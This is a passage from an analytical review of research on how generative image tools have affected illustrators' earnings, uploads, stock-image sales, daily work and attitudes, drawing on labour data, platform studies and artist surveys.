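The biggest problem with applying Makridis's study to illustrators is that its exposure score rates what language models such as the one behind ChatGPT can do and leaves out image generators. A composer who writes many grant applications could score higher than an illustrator. Suppose illustrators had a low score and lost 10% of their income to Midjourney, while an occupation with a high score lost 2% to ChatGPT. The comparison would suggest that exposure to AI had raised earnings by 8 percentage points. The study is reasonable evidence that language models didn't ruin artists' pay by 2024, but it can't show whether image generators hurt illustrators.

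Official statistics also describe illustrators poorly. Makridis prefers the Census Bureau's data because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey covers only salaried workers. The US occupational classification groups illustrators with painters and sculptors, so the group's average can hide a loss of commissions among illustrators. The employer survey also bases each year's figure on three years of responses, which smooths out sudden changes. If design employment fell by 15% in one year, and the Bureau simply averaged three years, the published figure would at first show a fall of only 5%.

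Britain's Labour Force Survey counts self-employed people, but so few households were responding by October 2023 that the Office for National Statistics suspended estimates based on it. Each respondent represents several hundred people, so ten more illustrators in the sample can add thousands to the national count. Changes of a few per cent a year in a trade this small would be very hard to detect.

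### Adobe's count of job advertisements

The most optimistic figures come from Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026), which argues, partly from counts of US job ads, that AI is redistributing creative work rather than replacing it. Ads for creative professionals rose 8%, from roughly 10,500 in September 2025 to 11,300 in April 2026, and the share asking for AI skills rose from 10% to 15%.

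Adobe took the September count from the job sites Indeed, Behance and Dribbble, and the April count from a data company, Revelio Labs. Adobe says it had to switch because Indeed changed its policy. The new source may cover more sites or sort jobs differently, which could easily account for the difference of 800 advertisements. April and September are also different points in the hiring year, so even the same source might have shown a rise.

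About four-fifths of the growth came from advertisements that mention AI. Based on Adobe's percentages, those rose from about 1,050 to 1,700, while all the others rose from about 9,450 to 9,600. The advertisements that mention AI may be for new jobs, or for the same designer jobs with AI skills added to the requirements. Adobe leans towards the second explanation, since it calls them existing roles.

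The conclusion suits Adobe, which sells AI image tools. Adobe acknowledges that six months is too short to show a long-term trend and that an advertisement is not a hire. A more basic limit for illustrators is that publishers commission book covers by contacting an illustrator or agent, not by advertising a job, so Adobe's count might not change even if every American publisher stopped commissioning covers.

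### Salaried designers

Graphic designers are easier to track than illustrators because most have salaries. In an early account, when only 9.3% of US companies reported recent use of generative AI in production, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs found no significant link between AI exposure and job growth or pay across the economy. They did see an effect in some fields, with employment growth falling below its trend in graphic design, marketing consulting, office administration and telephone call centres. The bank's *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* describes some displacement of graphic designers, but calls the affected part of the job market relatively small.

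Growth below trend is a weaker finding than a fall in jobs. An industry whose employment growth slows from 2% a year to 0.5% is below trend but still adding jobs. Comparing an industry with its own past also does not establish the cause of a slowdown, since design firms could be growing slowly because their clients are short of money. The figure for the graphic design industry covers only firms that specialise in design, so it leaves out designers employed by other businesses, such as supermarket chains.

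US payroll records suggest that AI may be hurting young workers more than experienced ones. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data from the payroll company ADP and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to others, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks, and employers mostly adjusted the number of people they employed, with little change in pay. These figures cover many occupations, so they don't establish that young designers lost 16% of their jobs. They do show how a trade can change while its average salary stays the same, if employers keep their existing staff and hire fewer beginners.

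### Why average pay can hold steady while work disappears

Freelance demand can fall while measured average earnings stay stable, partly because the studies cover different people. Payroll data leave out freelancers, and a salaried designer's pay doesn't fall when a small business makes its own poster instead of hiring a freelancer.

Average fees can also rise because the lowest-paid work has disappeared. Suppose a group of illustrators has ten commissions, six at £200 and four at £800, for a total of £4,400 and an average of £440. If clients then use a generator for four of the £200 jobs, the remaining six commissions bring in £3,600, or 18% less, but the average fee rises to £600 even though no client is paying more.

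Demirci and colleagues found signs of this in writing and coding work. Clients who posted such jobs both before and after ChatGPT's release raised their maximum budgets by about 6% relative to manual work, and the jobs became slightly more complex. Bids per job rose by nearly 9%, so freelancers faced more competition for the remaining work. Zhu's explanation is that AI took the simpler, shorter jobs and left the complex ones that pay better. The study doesn't report the same calculation for images, but logos and simple illustrations are an obvious parallel.

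Average pay can also rise because low earners leave the trade. If 100 illustrators earn £24,000 on average and the 20 lowest earners, on £8,000 each, leave, the average for the other 80 is £28,000. Statistics on working illustrators would show average pay rising by a sixth, although nobody's income had improved.

Chin and colleagues' Upwork data suggest that on freelance sites, too, the amount of work changes more than hourly pay. Advertised hourly rates for AI-related jobs were only about 1.5% higher than for similar jobs unrelated to AI, but freelancers hired for them worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. If demand can rise that much while rates barely change, it could probably also fall a long way while rates barely change.

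Hourly pay can also fall without a change in annual income if artists work longer hours. An illustrator who made £30,000 from 1,800 hours earned £16.67 an hour. If she now needs 2,000 hours to make the same amount because each client wants more versions, her hourly pay has dropped 10%, to £15. Makridis found roughly this combination of steady earnings and longer hours among the more exposed artists, though he couldn't tell whether AI was the reason.

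## What happened on picture-sharing sites and stock image libraries

Picture-sharing sites and stock libraries date every upload, so they provide a record of what artists make, rather than what clients ask for in job postings. Economists have used these dates to follow large numbers of artists on a Japanese art site and in a stock library before and after image generators arrived. On both, people who worked without AI uploaded fewer pictures afterwards.

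### Illustrators on Pixiv after October 2022

Pixiv is the world's largest site for pictures in the style of Japanese comics and animation, and had more than 100 million registered users by 2024. Viewing is free, and artists earn money from the site indirectly by selling subscriptions to extra work, taking private requests or advertising their printed books.

On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan added an image generator to NovelAI, its subscription service for writers. The generator was unusually good at drawing anime characters, and a subscription cost as little as $10 a month. Kim and colleagues later counted 359,701 posts with NovelAI tags on the picture-sharing site Pixiv, compared with about 11,000 each for DALL-E and Midjourney. By November 2022, AI pictures made up 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics.

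The gap arose because a comic needs the same character in every panel, and the generators of 2022 couldn't keep a character consistent. When Kim and colleagues gave NovelAI the same prompt twice, for a character in a business suit playing a guitar, the two images showed different guitars and shirts.

Comic artists were a useful comparison group because they used the same site and went through the same seasons as illustrators, but few comics were made with a generator. Kim and colleagues used difference-in-differences, the method of the freelance studies, to compare 674,668 illustrators with 59,887 comic artists, all of whom had posted before the launch. They also adjusted for the changing popularity of each franchise, such as Pokémon. The two groups' uploads had moved together before October 2022. Over the next six months, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists'. The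 average illustrator posted about 1.6 pictures a month, so this is roughly one fewer picture every six months.

Only 0.49% of the established illustrators made more than half of their later posts with an AI generator, though this figure excludes anyone who used one for a rough sketch and then drew the picture by hand. Newcomers supplied about 90% of the AI pictures. About 23,000 AI users joined as illustrators in those six months, and in a typical month each posted about 15 pictures, ten times as many as an established illustrator.

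### Who cut back most

The most productive 1% of illustrators, who had posted at least 12 pictures a month, cut their uploads by about 15%. The rest of the more productive half cut theirs by 7% to 10%, while the less productive half posted 7% more than before. Kim and colleagues speculate that generators helped less experienced artists with sketches and details. They also note that earlier studies, which found falls of 21% to 38%, followed only prominent or prolific artists and so probably overstated the effect on everyone else.

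Illustrators who linked to paid sites in most of their posts cut their uploads by 14.3% relative to comic artists who did the same, while other illustrators cut theirs by 9.4% relative to other comic artists. This is the closest the study comes to addressing income, but the larger drop appears to come from a change among the comic artists. The paper's estimates imply that comic artists who sold their work raised their uploads by about 12% relative to other comic artists, and that illustrators who sold theirs held up slightly better than illustrators who didn't.

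The 14.3% estimate is right if illustrators with something to sell would otherwise have kept pace with those comic artists. But Kim and colleagues mention that the comic artists may have posted more to advertise for an unusually large Comic Market in August 2022, the first summer edition of this fair for self-published books since the pandemic break. If the fairs kept recovering over the winter, some of the gap is unrelated to AI.

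### Lost attention and crowded franchises

Kim and colleagues studied why bookmarks fell on Pixiv. Viewers bookmark a picture to save it to a personal collection, and the site records the date of each bookmark. After the launch, the average illustration collected 28.5% to 32.4% fewer bookmarks a month than it would have if illustrations had kept pace with comics. Illustrators turn viewers into subscribers and customers, so the drop gave them less reason to post each new picture.

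Kim and colleagues also measured competition from AI pictures directly. Nearly three-quarters of the illustrations on Pixiv are fan art of an existing game, comic or animation. For each of 56 franchises, and for artists' original work, the researchers divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. The video game Genshin Impact had the highest ratio, and the comic series Detective Conan had almost no AI pictures. The differences probably depend on how many pictures were available for training, how strictly owners enforce their copyright, and whether somebody had already fine-tuned a generator on the characters.

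The estimates imply that if a franchise gained one AI picture for every two illustrations it used to get, its illustrators lost a further 45% of their bookmarks per picture and posted a further 7% fewer pictures, compared with a franchise that had no AI pictures. The link with bookmarks is very strong, which is good evidence that AI pictures took viewers away. There is only suggestive evidence that artists posted less because they lost viewers, since the link with uploads is weak enough that it could be chance. Some may have stopped posting out of anger, or to keep their work out of training collections.

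The most exposed illustrators also changed what they posted slightly. Pixiv's artists label their pictures with tags such as "black hair" so that viewers can find them. Among the 15% of illustrators whose tags AI users favoured most, the share of such tags fell by about two percentage points, from around 20%. The 15% who worked on the most crowded franchises spread out a little, adding an average of 0.06 franchises a month, equivalent to one artist in 17 taking up a second franchise. Part of the change in tags would probably have happened anyway, because Kim and colleagues chose the first group by the tags it used before the launch, and people who are far from the average at one time tend to be closer to it later.

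### What the Pixiv figures leave out

Upload counts don't measure income, because an illustrator could post less and earn the same from loyal subscribers, or post as much as ever while receiving far fewer private requests. Kim and colleagues also can't see what artists did on other sites.

The data include each artist only until that artist's last post. An illustrator who stopped posting in October 2022 therefore drops out instead of counting as someone who posts nothing. If more illustrators than comic artists stopped posting, the true fall is larger than 10.1%.

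The data end in March 2023 because in May Pixiv restricted mass uploads and changed how viewers filter AI pictures. They cover six months of one early generator, which is long enough to show a first reaction but too short for artists to have settled into new habits.

Comics would make a poor comparison group today because generators now keep characters consistent, so comic artists face the same competition as illustrators. If AI now cut illustrators' uploads by 20% and comic artists' by 12%, the comparison would show a fall of only about 9%, because it would count the comic artists' losses as change that would have happened without AI. Researchers repeating the study would do better to compare franchises that have many AI pictures with those that have few, or sites that allow AI pictures with sites that ban them.

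### A stock library that admitted AI pictures

One stock image marketplace's rules let researchers compare subjects open to AI pictures with subjects closed to them. In December 2022 it announced that artists could sell AI pictures if they labelled them, but not as "editorial" content, which shows real brands or illustrates the news. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared about 1,450 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as Starbucks and Chanel. The ban doesn't depend on how good generators are, so this comparison stays useful as they improve, unlike comparisons that rely on comics.

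The labels are fairly reliable. People and software both check each submission, and the marketplace suspends sellers who hide their use of AI. It also charges the same for every picture, so sellers gain little from a false label.

Goldberg presented updated results in May 2026, and the abstract of his talk, Kellogg School of Management's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), gives these changes in the markets that admitted AI pictures:

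| | All pictures | Pictures made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures | up 136% | down 15% |
| Active artists | up 47% | down 29% |
| Sales | up 82% | down 28% |
| Quality score | up 10% | up 2% |

Suppose 100 artists, none using AI, together sold 100 pictures a month. By these estimates, their market would now have 147 artists and 182 monthly sales. Only 71 artists would still be selling pictures made without AI, and they would share 72 of those sales. Each would make 20% more pictures to sell about as many as before. These figures are only a guide because the percentages are averages over many markets. Some of the 29 who stopped may have switched entirely to AI pictures instead of leaving.

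Buyers bought more AI images in total, but they also had many more to choose from. Stanford Graduate School of Business's account of the research describes them as choosing AI images over human ones. But in the hypothetical market, images made without AI are 36% of the new supply and 40% of sales, so each one still sells slightly better than an AI image, though about 15% less often than it did before the change.

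The growth in total sales is the least certain of these figures. The data show whether a picture has ever sold, but not when or how often, so Goldberg and Lam (2025) assumed that any picture that sold did so in its first month. Under that assumption, total sales rose by 48%. When they spread the sales over later months, as a small sample suggested they should, the rise was only 13%. Sales of pictures made without AI fell by similar amounts under the two assumptions, 32% and 34%.

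Artists also began to leave before any AI pictures were on sale. The marketplace announced its new policy six months before putting it into effect, and in that time the supply of pictures made without AI fell by about 14%. AI pictures on that site can't have caused this part of the fall. Artists may have left in protest or because they expected worse to come, and buyers may already have been generating pictures elsewhere.

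The two kinds of market are also not closely matched. Before the change, 82% of new pictures in the branded markets sold, compared with 24% in the ordinary ones. Some artists may have moved from ordinary markets, such as tennis balls, to branded ones, such as Starbucks, which would add pictures to the comparison group and exaggerate the loss in the ordinary markets. Goldberg and Lam repeated the calculation with more closely matched markets and got broadly similar results.

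### Whether the pictures got better and more varied

In the 2025 version, the quality score came from software trained on pictures from before the change to predict whether a picture would sell. Given one picture that sold and one that didn't, it scored the one that sold higher about 72% of the time. A high score therefore means that a picture resembles what buyers wanted in 2022. Generators learn from similar pictures, so they should score well. In 2025 Goldberg and Lam put the overall gain at under 1%, so the new figure of 10% probably depends on a different way of building the score. The small rise among pictures made without AI probably means that weaker artists left.

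The findings on variety have shifted. In 2025 Goldberg and Lam reported that AI pictures widened the range on offer, although pictures made without AI became slightly less varied. According to a 2026 abstract from the Kellogg School of Management, AI pictures cluster in a narrow part of the range, which may limit their value, while artists who don't use AI have moved into niches.

That move fits a pattern in the 2025 paper. The supply of pictures made without AI fell by 13% in smaller markets and 25% in larger ones, while their sales fell by 23% and 38%, respectively. Goldberg and Lam nevertheless describe niche markets as particularly at risk, because AI supply grew fastest there. A niche may protect its artists for a while before AI pictures fill it.

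Legal rules also gave some protection. A picture that shows a person needs a signed release, which is harder to obtain for a generated face that may resemble somebody real. Where most pictures showed people, the supply of pictures made without AI fell by 17%, compared with 23% elsewhere. Their sales fell by a little under a third in both cases, so the release rule seems to have limited the fall in supply but not in sales.

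### Artists who adopted the tools

So few established Pixiv artists took up AI that Kim and colleagues focused on those who didn't. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), Zhou and Lee used more than 4 million pictures from another large art-sharing site to compare about 5,800 adopters with non-adopters. They counted anyone who had posted at least one picture tagged as AI, or posted in an AI art group, as an adopter. This definition is much looser than the Pixiv study's, so the two adoption rates can't be compared.

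Boston University's *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art* (2024) found that adopters of generative image tools posted about 50% more pictures in the month they began and twice their old number in the month after. Their output then settled at 25% above its old level.

Other users also became more likely to mark the pictures as favourites, doing so on 2% of views before adoption and 3% six months later. Part of the increase may come from a change in audience, since artists who start posting in AI groups reach viewers who already like AI art.

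Zhou and Lee measured the novelty of pictures' content and visual style. For content, they used software to describe each picture in words, then calculated how far the description was from those of earlier pictures. For style, they compared the pictures themselves. After artists adopted generative image tools, the average novelty of their content fell, while their most novel content became slightly more novel, an increase that was barely statistically significant. In visual style, both the average and the most novel pictures became less novel. Adopters seem to have tried more subjects, repeated themselves more often and settled into a similar look.

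The pictures at the edge could be the work of a few exceptional artists or of many people who each got lucky occasionally. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using data on 31,076 artists up to December 2023. They mapped each picture's subject as a point and drew the smallest boundary that enclosed all the points. A picture at a corner of this boundary has a more extreme subject than those around it. They counted how many corners came from adopters and how many from other artists.

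Midjourney's release in February 2022 made no immediate difference. Artists who adopted AI began to pull ahead of those who didn't after Stable Diffusion 1.5, which users could fine-tune, came out that October. The top 10% of adopters supplied nearly 35% of the group's corner pictures before the tools arrived and about 23% by late 2023. Among artists who didn't adopt AI, the top 10% supplied more than 30% throughout.

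The gain came entirely from making more pictures. Adopters supplied 2.2% more corner pictures than other artists. When Zhou and colleagues randomly discarded the adopters' extra pictures, about 48% of their output, the adopters supplied 2.1% fewer. Adopters made nearly twice as many pictures, but each one was less likely to be new.

The score measures how unusual a picture is, so a strange image could score well even if it were poorly made, while a fine portrait of an old man would not. The site also caters to hobbyists, so the results may not apply to illustrators who work for art directors. Artists chose whether to adopt the tools, and those who did may already have been becoming more motivated. Zhou and Lee tested for this in 2024 and found no sign that it explained their results.

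### Whether trained artists gain more than newcomers

Artistic training could make a generator more useful, because trained artists have better ideas and a better eye for which results to keep. Zhou and Lee found some support for this. Among artists who adopted generators, those whose earlier work had been the most visually original gained the most favourites when they tried new subjects, but they tended to lose favourites when they pushed the visual style further. These are correlations. Zhou and Lee suggest that ideas and selection will matter more than manual skill.

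Other evidence suggests that people who start from a lower level benefit more. In the 2025 study, artists who had explored least before adoption raised their output the most and gained the most from it, while the adventurous artists' output hardly changed. Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran an experiment with short stories, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, and found that ideas from a language model improved ratings most for the less creative writers. The ideas also made the stories more alike.

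A tool can improve weak work without making it as good as strong work. *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity* reports that, in its experiment, the generator's pictures were nearly as creative as those of non-artists when a person added an idea to a basic prompt.

None of these studies compares people with and without art training using the same generator for paid work, so they can't settle the question. I think newcomers gain more relative to where they started, because they could make almost nothing before, while experienced artists keep an advantage in choosing what to make. Experienced artists on Pixiv missed most of their possible gain because so few of them used the tools openly.

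### Why a growing market can have fewer people in it

Under a stock library subscription of $30 a month for ten pictures, the artist receives about $1 for each picture a buyer uses. If an artist uploads 100 pictures and 24 of them sell once, as was typical in the ordinary markets before the change, they earn $24. If each picture sells 15% less often, they earn about $20. Artists who need an hour per picture were already earning very little. A small fall is enough to make some of them stop, while a seller who can generate 100 pictures in an afternoon will still upload them for $20.

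In stock image libraries, supply grows even though each picture earns less, and buyers find more that suits them. Human artists can leave even if the market isn't shrinking and AI pictures are no better than theirs. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) describes the same process in publishing, where books containing AI text sell little on average but are so numerous that they take sales and top rankings from others. On Pixiv, pictures compete in a similar way for attention instead of money, because viewers have limited time.

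Buyers who only need a suitable picture gain the most, along with the newcomers who sell to them. Artists who adopt the tools produce more and receive more approval, but nobody has measured their income. The stock image marketplace probably gains too, but less than the growth in sales suggests, because subscribers pay nothing extra when they use more of their monthly allowance. Pixiv earns money from advertising, subscriptions and a 10% commission on artists' sales, so it benefits from AI pictures if they attract more visitors than they drive away.

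Artists who don't use AI lose out, especially those whose pictures a generator can easily replace. Buyers who want a picture made by a person also lose some choice. In the 2025 version of the stock library study, sales of human-made pictures became more concentrated, roughly as if a market with seven equal sellers now had five.

Goldberg and Lam raise the longer-term concern that a steep fall in original work would leave less new material for training future generators. Buyers who pick the cheapest suitable picture and sellers who generate pictures have no reason to take that into account.

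## How the daily work of artists has changed

Most of the evidence on how artists' daily work has changed comes from surveys and interviews, and it depends heavily on who agreed to take part. Upload dates and sales records can't show how artists spend a working day. An illustrator may have as many clients as in 2021 but now start each job from a picture the client generated, work to a shorter deadline, and film herself drawing in case someone accuses her of using AI.

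### What 378 visual artists reported

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a survey of 378 professional visual artists, conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. The researchers work at Carnegie Mellon University, and Jiang is also a professional illustrator. The respondents include illustrators, graphic designers, animators, 3D artists and tattoo artists. Three-quarters make their living mainly from art, and 59% of those who gave a location live in the United States.

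Flyers at a convention and personal invitations brought in 35 people. The other 343 came through a short form that artists in Jiang's network shared on social media. Applicants had to show that they were professionals, for example by sending a portfolio, before they received a personal link. This kept out impostors but didn't make the sample typical, because artists who enjoy Midjourney are less likely to follow the people who shared the form. The researchers also acknowledge that advertising the study as being about AI's effects on the workplace may have attracted people with complaints.

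Of the respondents, 99% disliked generative AI, and 92% disliked it strongly. This near-unanimous dislike probably reflects Jiang's network as well as the profession. Creative Boom's *The state of the creative industry 2026* (2026), which surveyed 882 creative professionals worldwide, describes a workforce that uses AI tools without trusting them.

Among the Carnegie Mellon respondents, 85% never use generative AI at work and 88% never use image generators. Some had tried early versions and stopped, either because the results were poor or because they learned that developers had used artists' pictures without permission. Some of those who do use AI use chatbots for side tasks, such as finding keywords for Amazon listings, and only a handful chose to use image generators. If artists who use AI were a third as likely to respond as those who don't, the true share of users would be about 35%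 instead of 15%, still a minority.

Artists who avoid the tools still encounter AI-generated images at work. In the survey, 45% of respondents come across them every day and another 25% every week. Their clients and bosses disagree about AI. About a third of respondents said they were encouraged to use it, a third said they were discouraged, and 32% said neither. Some of them chose "neither" because their clients wanted opposite things. One illustrator's publishing clients enforce a ban, while advertising clients are less strict.

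Among respondents, 33% said that clients or employers now expect work sooner, and 65% had seen no change. In the AOI's British survey, the figure was similar, at 27%. Shorter deadlines also affect artists who never use image generators. Suppose a publisher used to allow ten working days for a cover that takes 20 hours, and now allows five. The illustrator must spend four hours a day on it instead of two, so she can work on two covers at a time instead of four. She can finish as many covers in a month as before only if orders arrive at even intervals, which is rare in freelance work.

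Most answers about careers were negative. Of the respondents, 54% said AI had reduced their income and 43% reported no effect, but 90% thought it had reduced their opportunities to earn. At least a third of the sample therefore saw fewer opportunities without reporting a loss of income. Some of them may still have work from long-standing clients, and others may be describing what they fear. Three-quarters said their job or client base had become less secure, and 77% saw harm to their career growth. Asked about the future of their careers, 61% were negative and 17% positive.

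### Why freelancers and employees describe AI differently

In the written answers to the same survey, most artists who said they were discouraged from using AI were freelancers or dealt directly with clients. Their clients worried about copyright, quality and reputation. Artists who said they were encouraged to use it tended to have formal jobs. One said that a former boss had told staff that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai", and that the instruction stood even though every department that tried AI reported that it did some things well and others much worse. Another called AI "highly encouraged to the point that it feels mandatory".

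Part of this contrast comes from which clients a freelancer still has. An illustrator who had ten clients in 2022 might have lost four who now make their own pictures with ChatGPT, while four others forbid AI and two don't mind it. She would truthfully say that most of her remaining clients discourage AI, although as many of her original clients adopted it as banned it. Some freelancers also choose clients who discourage AI. One illustrator in the survey said that many clients came partly because the illustrator doesn't use it.

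AI affects freelancers mainly by reducing their work, while employees keep their salary but come under pressure to change how they work. A manager can decide how employees work as well as what they produce, and an employee who refuses risks losing their only employer. Jiang and colleagues heard from an illustrator and animator who avoids discussing AI with managers to prevent arguments.

A textbook publisher in Malaysia hired Ain Moses, 25, as an illustrator after she completed a degree in graphic design in 2025. *Hired to draw, told to prompt* (Azmi, 2026) quotes her as saying that she "ended up becoming a prompt editor". She typed instructions into a generator until it produced the picture the publisher wanted. Her story drew attention because it went viral on Instagram, so it shows what can happen in such a job but not how common it is.

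### Starting from a picture the client generated

Clients used to describe a picture in words and perhaps attach a moodboard. Some now send an image they generated with AI. A 3D artist in the Carnegie Mellon survey doesn't use image generators but has had to "springboard off" clients' generated pictures. Some illustrators told the AOI that they redraw or refine such pictures for pay.

When clients bring a generated picture instead of a moodboard, the first stage of a commission changes most. A moodboard leaves the pose and lighting to the illustrator, but a generated picture looks finished, so it settles them, often by accident. If the client typed only "woman on a beach at dusk", the program determined the pose, the viewpoint and the colour of the sky. Once the client likes the result, these accidental choices become requirements. The illustrator can copy them or spend unpaid time explaining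 why the picture would work better another way.

Repairing a generated picture can take longer than clients expect. Illustrators who draw digitally usually keep lines, colours and background on separate layers, so they can move a figure without disturbing the scenery. A generated picture often arrives as a single flat image, so moving a figure leaves a hole to fill. Current editing tools can fill many of these holes, but clients have the tools too, so illustrators will increasingly be sent the repairs that the software got wrong. The client may still expect a small bill because the picture looks nearly done.

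Redrawing also carries a legal risk. Generators sometimes produce near copies of pictures in their training data, and an illustrator who traces one may copy another artist's work without knowing it. Illustrators often have to promise in their commissioning contracts that the work is original.

TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art* describes customers who generate a picture, are happy with it, and then pay an artist to remake it by hand. One company, Art & See, sells this as a service. The artist is paid to draw or paint, but someone else has already made most of the decisions about what the picture shows.

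### Copies of four illustrators' styles

Clients can also imitate an illustrator by fine-tuning an image generator on the illustrator's work. In *Copying style, Extracting value*, Porquet, Wang and Chilton (2025) asked four professional illustrators in New York, aged 29 to 33 and with eight to eleven years of experience, to judge such copies. With the illustrators' consent, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from 2022, on 30 pictures from each illustrator's online portfolio. Each illustrator then spent two to three hours making pictures with the model trained on their own work, discussed them in an interview, and looked at pictures from the other three models.

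The four illustrators recognised pieces of their work in the models' images, such as textures, colours and ways of shading, but none thought these added up to their style. One liked a texture on the ground but couldn't tell whether it was meant to be grass or rock, two things she would have drawn differently. Another found a neon green he uses, but it was next to colours he would never put beside it.

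Porquet and colleagues attribute this to the technique, which treats style as a surface that software can lay over any subject, whereas illustrators consider the subject part of the style. One illustrator recalled a school exhibition of self-portraits where the others drew their faces and she drew herself holding herself in her hands, because she couldn't convey her style in a face alone. Some illustrators found the models more convincing when they asked for things they liked to draw, such as oversized flowers or Humpty Dumpty in a bow tie, than when the researchers asked for a standard scene.

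The illustrators judged copies of each other's work less harshly than copies of their own. One, who said she didn't know a colleague's work very well, was startled by how well a model had captured the colleague's brushwork. The colleague thought the same pictures lacked that quality, the care she takes in making each line thicker or thinner. Another illustrator said he compares copies of his own pictures with a "database in my head". Friends who knew each other's drawings well were quicker to spot mistakes, such as a boot that the artist would never have drawn.

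A copy of an illustrator's style can fail by the illustrator's standards and still meet a client's needs, because clients judge it more as a colleague would than as the illustrator would. An art director may know an illustrator from five or six pictures on a moodboard, where colour, texture and shading stand out, and the models copied these best. Readers will glance at the published picture without the illustrator's own work beside it. The client needs a picture that suits one article or advertisement, and loses nothing if the style never develops further.

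Clients accepted imitations of illustrators' styles before image generators existed. According to Porquet and colleagues, design studios have long saved money by asking salaried staff to draw in a freelancer's style, and copyright law protects individual pictures but not styles. They conclude that fine-tuning a generator to reproduce a style mostly helps companies buy illustration more cheaply and offers illustrators little as a creative tool.

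A weakness of the study is that it includes no clients, only illustrators' descriptions of them. One illustrator described a client who wanted 30 pictures and an animation in two weeks and was "prompting me like an AI". The client liked her picture of a city and asked for the same thing in a close-up of a train. She had to find a new way of drawing to get the same feeling, and she thought the client depended on her ability to do that. If she is right, a copied style is less likely to satisfy a client who needs thirty pictures of different subjects than one who needs a single picture.

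None of the four illustrators feared replacement. But the researchers had approached seven, and two of the three who declined said it would be too confronting to see a machine easily reproduce their life's work, so the study may have missed the most worried people. The four also judged a 2022 model, and generators have improved considerably since. Porquet and colleagues reply that the illustrators objected to the logic of the technique, regardless of any particular model's quality. They may be right, but the objection protects an illustrator's income only if clients see the difference and care about it.

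### Proving that a person made the picture

Some artists who don't use generators now spend time proving it. One respondent to the Carnegie Mellon survey had seen other artists falsely accused and now records the process of making most pieces. Another said that people online look at art less to enjoy it and more to work out whether AI made it. Accused artists can lose work. A scientific illustrator and concept artist said that art directors "will blacklist immediately" anyone they catch using AI.

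When few artists secretly use image generators, most of those accused of it can be innocent. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 artists who post work in a community secretly use a generator, and viewers accuse 60% of them and 10% of everyone else. That produces 30 correct accusations and 95 false ones, so about three in four of the accused did nothing wrong. If 300 artists secretly used a generator and viewers were just as good at spotting them, 72% of accusations would be correct, but honest artists would still face a 10% risk of being accused.

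*But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) examines how some online communities for digital art commissions settle disputes over whether an artist used AI. They hold an "AI duidu", from the Chinese for a wager, in which the accused artist draws live with money at stake. Participants suggested improvements, including an e-commerce platform to hold the money, certified voters, and observers in the same room to prevent cheating off camera. Even a well-run test can mislead, because someone who draws well on camera may still have generated the disputed picture, and an honest artist who works slowly may do badly with an audience watching.

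Artists in that study also keep sketches, project files and recordings as evidence. They have a reason to avoid sudden changes of style, which can look suspicious. Avoiding them conflicts with how illustrators develop. One of the four participants in the style-copying study said that an unfamiliar brief makes her uncomfortable and she dislikes her first sketches, but her work then changes for the better. An illustrator who fears accusations may turn such a brief down.

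*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) reports that new artists run a higher risk of being accused of using AI because they have not yet developed a signature style. They also have fewer old pictures to show as proof and fewer clients who would vouch for them.

### Studios where artists took up the tools

Some artists, particularly in game studios, have adopted generators with less resistance. Game artists already work almost entirely on screen and produce many quick versions of an idea before a team chooses one. The studio usually owns the work, so its artists don't lose later licence fees when a picture takes less time.

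For *An Adapt-or-Die Type of Situation* (2023), Vimpari, Kultima and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals in the Finnish game industry in November and December 2022, within months of the first public generators. They recruited through Facebook groups and their own contacts. The invitation offered a demonstration to people who had never used a generator, but all 14 had already tried one, so the study covers only early users. *Generative AI in Game Development* (2025), a review of interview studies and similar research, describes the interviewees as optimistic about the creative possibilities but uneasy about ethics and commercial pressure to adopt the tools.

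The same review includes a survey of 42 people who mainly used generative AI for ideas, game assets and programming. It also describes a ten-day project in which two researchers, Begemann and Hutson, acted as developers and tried to use image and 3D generators in producing a game. They got good concept art but had trouble turning it into usable 3D models.

This difficulty has a lot to do with how concept artists work. *AIdeation* (2025), which began with interviews of 12 professional designers of game and film environments, divides the job into two phases. Designers first research and explore many rough ideas, then refine the approved idea into detailed specifications for the production team. A generator can supply fifty images of castles for the first phase in an afternoon. In the second phase, a modeller needs to know what the back of the castle looks like and how the gate opens, which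 a picture of the front doesn't show. Tools have improved since those experiments, so the gap has probably narrowed. But if generators mostly speed up the first phase, they take over the part of the job with the most freedom and leave artists the technical drawing.

Meng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art*, give the best evidence on how attitudes change, because they questioned the same people every year from 2021 to 2025. They recruited 17 Chinese digital painters, of whom 11 were professionals in game studios, publishing houses or design firms and six were hobbyists. Each year the painters completed a questionnaire and sat for an interview of 45 to 60 minutes. One question asked how positive they were, from 0 to 10, about using generative AI in creative work:

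| Year | Average score |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.18 |
| 2022 | 1.20 |
| 2023 | 5.07 |
| 2024 | 8.07 |
| 2025 | 7.57 |

In 2021, one painter saw the software as a toy. By 2022, another painter who had been curious the year before called AI pictures "shallow, soulless". The painters then began to use the tools at work, and their worry that AI would make everyone's art look alike fell from 7.40 to 2.57 in two years. Over the same period, their concern about copyright and authorship rose and stayed above 9.

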